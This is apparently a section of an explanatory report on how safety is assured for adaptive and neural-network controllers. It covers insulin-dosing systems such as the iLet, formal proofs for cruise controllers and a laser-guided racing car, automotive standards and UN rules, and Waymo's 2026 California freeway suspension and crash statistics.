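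According to Bagheri and colleagues, the FDA's most important requirement for these systems is that they not increase the frequency or severity of low and high glucose. This requirement involves a comparison across many patients, whereas a formal safety property covers every run. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' counterexample, in which the controller caused a low-glucose episode that would not otherwise have occurred, would refute the formal property without showing that the controller increases the overall number of such episodes.

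The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control deals more directly with uncertainty. It covers devices that adjust treatment automatically based on a patient's measurements. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider differences between patients and changes within one patient. The guidance also discusses fallback modes and the evidence needed to trust a computer model of a patient.

The FDA accepts the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal tests of new insulin algorithms, as Kushner and colleagues and several of the other studies mention, so manufacturers can move from simulation to human trials. A formal proof would need the virtual patients to cover every real patient, and the FDA's acceptance does not establish that they do.

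According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan for software that uses AI describes the intended later changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. The changes may be the same for all devices or differ between them.

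None of these documents requires a mathematical proof that covers every configuration. An assurance case can include such a proof as evidence, and Bagheri and colleagues note that FDA guidance suggests assurance cases for infusion pumps.

### An adaptive system on the market

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, which the FDA cleared in 2023 for people aged six and over, needs only the patient's body weight to start dosing insulin. It then adapts its background, correction and meal doses to how the patient's glucose responds. Patients announce whether a meal is their usual size, smaller or larger, without counting carbohydrates. Patients and doctors can't set the doses themselves, but they can choose among a few glucose targets.

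The doses change during use according to fixed rules, so a proof would have to cover every set of doses that these rules could produce. Changing the rules themselves would be a software modification that the manufacturer has to assess under the FDA's requirements.

If the sensor stops working, the iLet can continue for a limited time, using fingerstick glucose readings that the patient enters by hand and what it has already learned about the patient's insulin needs. This fallback keeps some insulin flowing. Switching the pump off would protect only against low glucose, and a long interruption in insulin can lead to ketoacidosis.

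In the main trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell et al., 2022), 219 people used the device for 13 weeks while 107 continued their usual treatment and wore a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over several months. It fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the device and stayed at 7.7 per cent in the other group. Among the 165 participants aged 6 to 17, it fell from 8.1 to 7.5 per cent with the device and stayed at 7.8 per cent without it.

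The evidence on severe hypoglycaemia is less clear. The rate was 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over 13 weeks, these rates correspond to about ten events with the device and three without it. The trial was therefore too small to determine whether the device changes the risk of such a rare event.

The public evidence for the iLet comes from clinical trials and testing, and no published formal proof covers its dosing algorithm. A proof for a patient model could cover combinations of meals, sensor errors and learned doses that may never occur in a trial. Researchers would still need clinical data to show that the model fits real patients.

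## How is this uncertainty handled in automotive control?

Engineers understand how a car moves much better than doctors understand how a patient's glucose responds to insulin. The car's surroundings are harder to model, including other drivers, road works and surfaces that confuse its sensors. Published proofs therefore depend on strong assumptions about the surroundings, and regulators rely mainly on other kinds of evidence.

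### Five seconds behind a braking car

The proof for the adaptive cruise controller from the 2026 competition is a good example. Simple equations describe each car's position, speed and acceleration. The acceleration moves towards the commanded value, covering about 63 per cent of the difference every half second, and air drag lowers it slightly. The lead car's command is always to brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the network chooses the follower's commands. For 5 seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed in metres per second.

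Sasaki and colleagues report that all four tools proved this. immrax took 0.12 seconds, but it assumed continuous feedback. JuliaReach took 0.49 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The network is frozen, despite the name "adaptive".

The proof shows that the cruise controller is safe only in a narrow set of conditions. Each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. If both cars could start at any speed from 0 to 40 metres per second, the proof would cover one 40,000th of the possible combinations of starting speeds. The lead car also starts about 2 metres per second faster than the follower, so the gap is still growing when the braking begins. After 5 seconds the lead car is still moving at about 23 metres per second, and it would need about 16 seconds to stop.

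This scenario is easy for the controller because it does not need to brake within the 5-second horizon. In the worst case, the gap starts at 79 metres, with the lead car moving at 32 metres per second and the follower at 30.2. The lead car travels about 139 metres in 5 seconds. A follower that held a constant speed would travel 151 metres, leaving a gap of 67 metres. The rule requires only 52 metres at that speed, and this follower would not break it until about 6.6 seconds after the start.

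The proof rules out some faults, such as a network that commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared throughout. The gap would then shrink to about 47 metres, while the rule would require about 64 at the follower's new speed. The problem is a useful test of verification tools but weak evidence about cruise control on real roads.

### Safety without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving statements about programs that interact with physical motion. Their method has three steps:

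1. An engineer writes a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state. With a theorem prover, the engineer proves that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for all time.
2. Software turns the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.
3. A network verifier checks this condition for every state in an inductive invariant. If it holds, the safety proof also applies to the network.

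As in other invariant proofs, errors cannot build up over time.

For cruise control, let p be the distance to the car in front, c the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. The invariant contains the states in which full braking can still prevent a crash:

p > 0 and p ≥ c² / (2B).

The network may brake at a rate b for the next control period T if full braking would still be enough afterwards:

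p − cT + ½bT² > (c − bT)² / (2B).

A second condition rules out a collision during the period itself. The study uses T = 0.1 and B = 100. If the distance is 5 and the closing speed is 25, full braking needs a distance of 25²/200, or about 3.1, so the state is still recoverable. If the network does not brake, the distance falls to 2.5 by the next decision, and a crash becomes unavoidable. To keep the state recoverable, the network has to brake at a rate of at least 22. In metres and seconds, the assumed maximum of 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so these numbers illustrate the method rather than describe a real car.

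Teuber and colleagues trained two networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four layers. They analysed distances up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. The larger network was unsafe because it output a forbidden action for about 3 per cent of inputs. In one simulated run, the car crashed after a wrong decision at a distance of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25.

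The tool N³V finds every region of inputs that contains a counterexample, not just a single counterexample. The network is linear within each region, so a solver can check exactly whether any point there breaks the condition. For the larger network, this check discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 false alarms, depending on how the tool approximated the curved conditions. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks with polynomial conditions. In this problem, the loop may start from any state in the invariant, so every counterexample is a state the loop can reach.

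Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network was safe everywhere except at distances below 0.08 and low relative speeds. They propose an emergency-braking fallback for this region.

The analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds. Finer approximations did not reliably save time. At three levels of increasing precision, the tool took 87, 300 and 139 seconds for the larger network, and 124, 70 and 102 seconds after retraining.

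Set-propagation tools did poorly on this problem, even though Teuber and colleagues tested them on only 0.009 per cent of the state space. NNV needed 711 seconds to prove safety over a period of 0.1 seconds, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict with any of the settings tried. Yet JuliaReach and CORA each proved the competition's cruise controller safe within a few seconds. Differences between the two problems probably explain part of this. Teuber and colleagues' invariant includes states in which the brakes can only just prevent a crash, so even a small over-approximation error leads to an "unknown" verdict. In the competition, even the worst starting state has a gap almost 27 metres larger than required.

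Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to show that the loop never leaves the invariant. Because NNV could handle only linear conditions, they had to leave out the states closest to the invariant's edge, which were the most likely to be unsafe. With one choice of settings, the analysis "verified" part of the range even for the original network, which has known counterexamples there.

The proof without a time limit assumes that the car in front drives at a constant speed forever, so it doesn't apply if that car brakes. The competition's proof covers braking, but only for 5 seconds. An engineer could write an envelope that allows the car in front to brake, but it would require larger gaps between the cars, and the network would have to pass a new check.

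### A racing car with a laser scanner

Both cruise controllers receive exact distances and speeds. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) examines a harder problem, in which a network steers a small racing car directly from laser measurements. The car drives down a hallway at up to 2.4 metres per second and turns right at a corner. Ten times a second, a scanner measures the distance to the walls along multiple rays, and the network chooses a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way.

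The car starts within a 20-centimetre range of positions across the middle of the hallway and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues trained networks with two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and tried to verify them with the tool Verisig. They divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and, if the proof failed, tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres.

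They also drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 networks that use 21 rays, first with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with the hallway unchanged. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Training and neurons per layer | Rays | Networks verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
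| DDPG, 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 41 | all but 2 of 100 pieces | no runs | no runs |
| TD3, 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | no runs | no runs |
| TD3, 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | no runs | no runs |

The tool crashed on one of the unverified networks. For the others, the researchers stopped the analysis after ten hours on the smallest pieces. None of these failures shows that a network is unsafe.

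The number of rays limits the method because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately. If a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a slight uncertainty in the car's heading also becomes a large uncertainty in the measured distance. The real scanner has 1,081 rays, but even with 41, each piece took an average of 3.3 hours. About 10 per cent of the total time went into analysing the network, and the rest into analysing the car and its scanner.

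With the surfaces covered, the seven verified networks had 64 safe runs out of 70 (91 per cent), and the five unverified ones had 45 out of 50 (90 per cent). These results don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving under this condition. They do show that the model was fairly accurate in that hallway, because most runs were safe with every network.

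In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more than Verisig's verdict. Each of the six TD3 networks had nine safe runs out of ten, including the one that Verisig could not verify. The two verified DDPG networks had 2 safe runs out of 20, and one of them crashed in all ten of its runs. The four unverified DDPG networks had 20 safe runs out of 40.

The crashes came from reflections, which occur when a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface and the scanner detects nothing there. The model used for the proof did not include this effect. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced it in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. The share of safe runs fell to 24 per cent for the verified network that always crashed in the hallway, and to 75 and 83 per cent for two TD3 networks. They could not train a network that reliably handled the missing rays.

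### Hazards without a malfunction

The racing car crashed even though nothing in it was broken. Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed, for example because a sensor has limits or a driver misunderstands the system.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, by changing the design or restricting its use, and then search for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of. An unknown scenario differs from a verifier's "unknown" verdict, which means that a cell of the initial set has no proof and its outcome is still open, even though the scenario is known. The reflective hallway was an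 unknown scenario until the car crashed in it, and splitting the initial set further would not have revealed it.

The standard accepts several kinds of evidence, including analysis, simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and derives a test target from it. If the criterion is fewer than one hazardous event per 100 million kilometres, then by the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million kilometres without such an event. Some risk always remains, and the manufacturer has to argue that it is not unreasonable and keep monitoring the cars after release.

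ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components in vehicles. It mainly requires an assurance argument, much like the assurance case for the artificial pancreas. The argument has to cover the training data as well as the finished network, because gaps in the data can lead to wrong outputs. A formal proof can support a claim in the argument, such as a limit on a network's output, but the manufacturer still has to justify the model used in the proof. The document also covers monitoring the system during operation and reassessing it after changes, so the argument for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

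### The UN rules

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. A new type of car needs approval before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant driver supervision. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour.

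Under this regulation, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must avoid hitting a car in front even if that car brakes as hard as it can, unless the car has just cut in too closely. This is a much harder requirement than the competition's braking at 2 metres per second squared. For a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation gives a formula. Provided that the manoeuvre is visible early enough, the system must prevent a collision if the time left before impact is more than

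v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, this is 1.35 seconds. In effect, the formula defines a set of configurations in which safety is mandatory and accepts that the system may be unable to prevent a crash outside it.

The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. Tests can sample only some of the configurations the formula covers, and the regulation does not require a proof for the rest. As a fallback, it requires the system to prompt the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits, and to stop the car if the driver does not respond.

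UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires the manufacturer to track the software versions that matter for approval and to assess whether each update affects the car's approved properties. If it does, the authority must approve the change. This suits controllers that stay frozen between releases. A network that kept learning on the road would be hard to fit into this system, because every car would soon have its own version.

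A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports from cars in service. It is based on the premise that no fixed list of tests can cover every traffic situation.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

The United States does not use the UN approval system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can restrict where they operate. On 11 November 2026, it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating cars on freeways without a human driver. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), it did so because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is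 Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which a Waymo car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. These rides had been available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on ordinary streets continued.

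The DMV and Waymo dealt with the problem by narrowing the operating domain to exclude freeways. This ruled out far more than the dangerous configurations, since most freeway driving does not involve a construction closure. But excluding only the closures would have required the car to recognise new ones from cones, signs and parked trucks, which it had already failed to do. It can tell whether a road is a freeway from a map.

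In ISO 21448 terms, construction closures were already a known hazardous scenario. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, but the DMV noted that the problem had continued. Such problems can persist when a learned system is repaired by example, because a fix that works for the closures in the test set may not work for a new one that looks different.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

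Waymo's cars also have a good crash record. The company estimates that over 271 million driverless miles, they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). It puts the reduction at 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

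Random variation in a count of 185 is only about 15 per cent either way, so chance cannot explain the difference. The estimate for human drivers is less certain, because it depends on how well Waymo matched the roads and on how many minor crashes people fail to report.

An independent study also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The study covered about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports.

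This statistical evidence estimates how often crashes happened on the roads where Waymo drove, with the software it used at the time. Unlike formal verification, it does not show that any set of configurations is free of crashes, and a rate averaged over all driving can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes a construction closure. The 271 million miles would then include about 2,700 such miles, and the cars could enter hundreds of closures without changing the crash rate, as long as they hit nobody. The crash record is therefore compatible with the DMV's concern, which was that cars kept entering active construction zones, something a crash rate does not measure.

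The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will continue freeway tests with trained specialists, so it can still collect evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need 2,995 encounters without a failure. Those closures would have to be a random sample of the ones the cars will meet later, and if Waymo updated the relevant software during the tests, the earlier encounters might no longer count.
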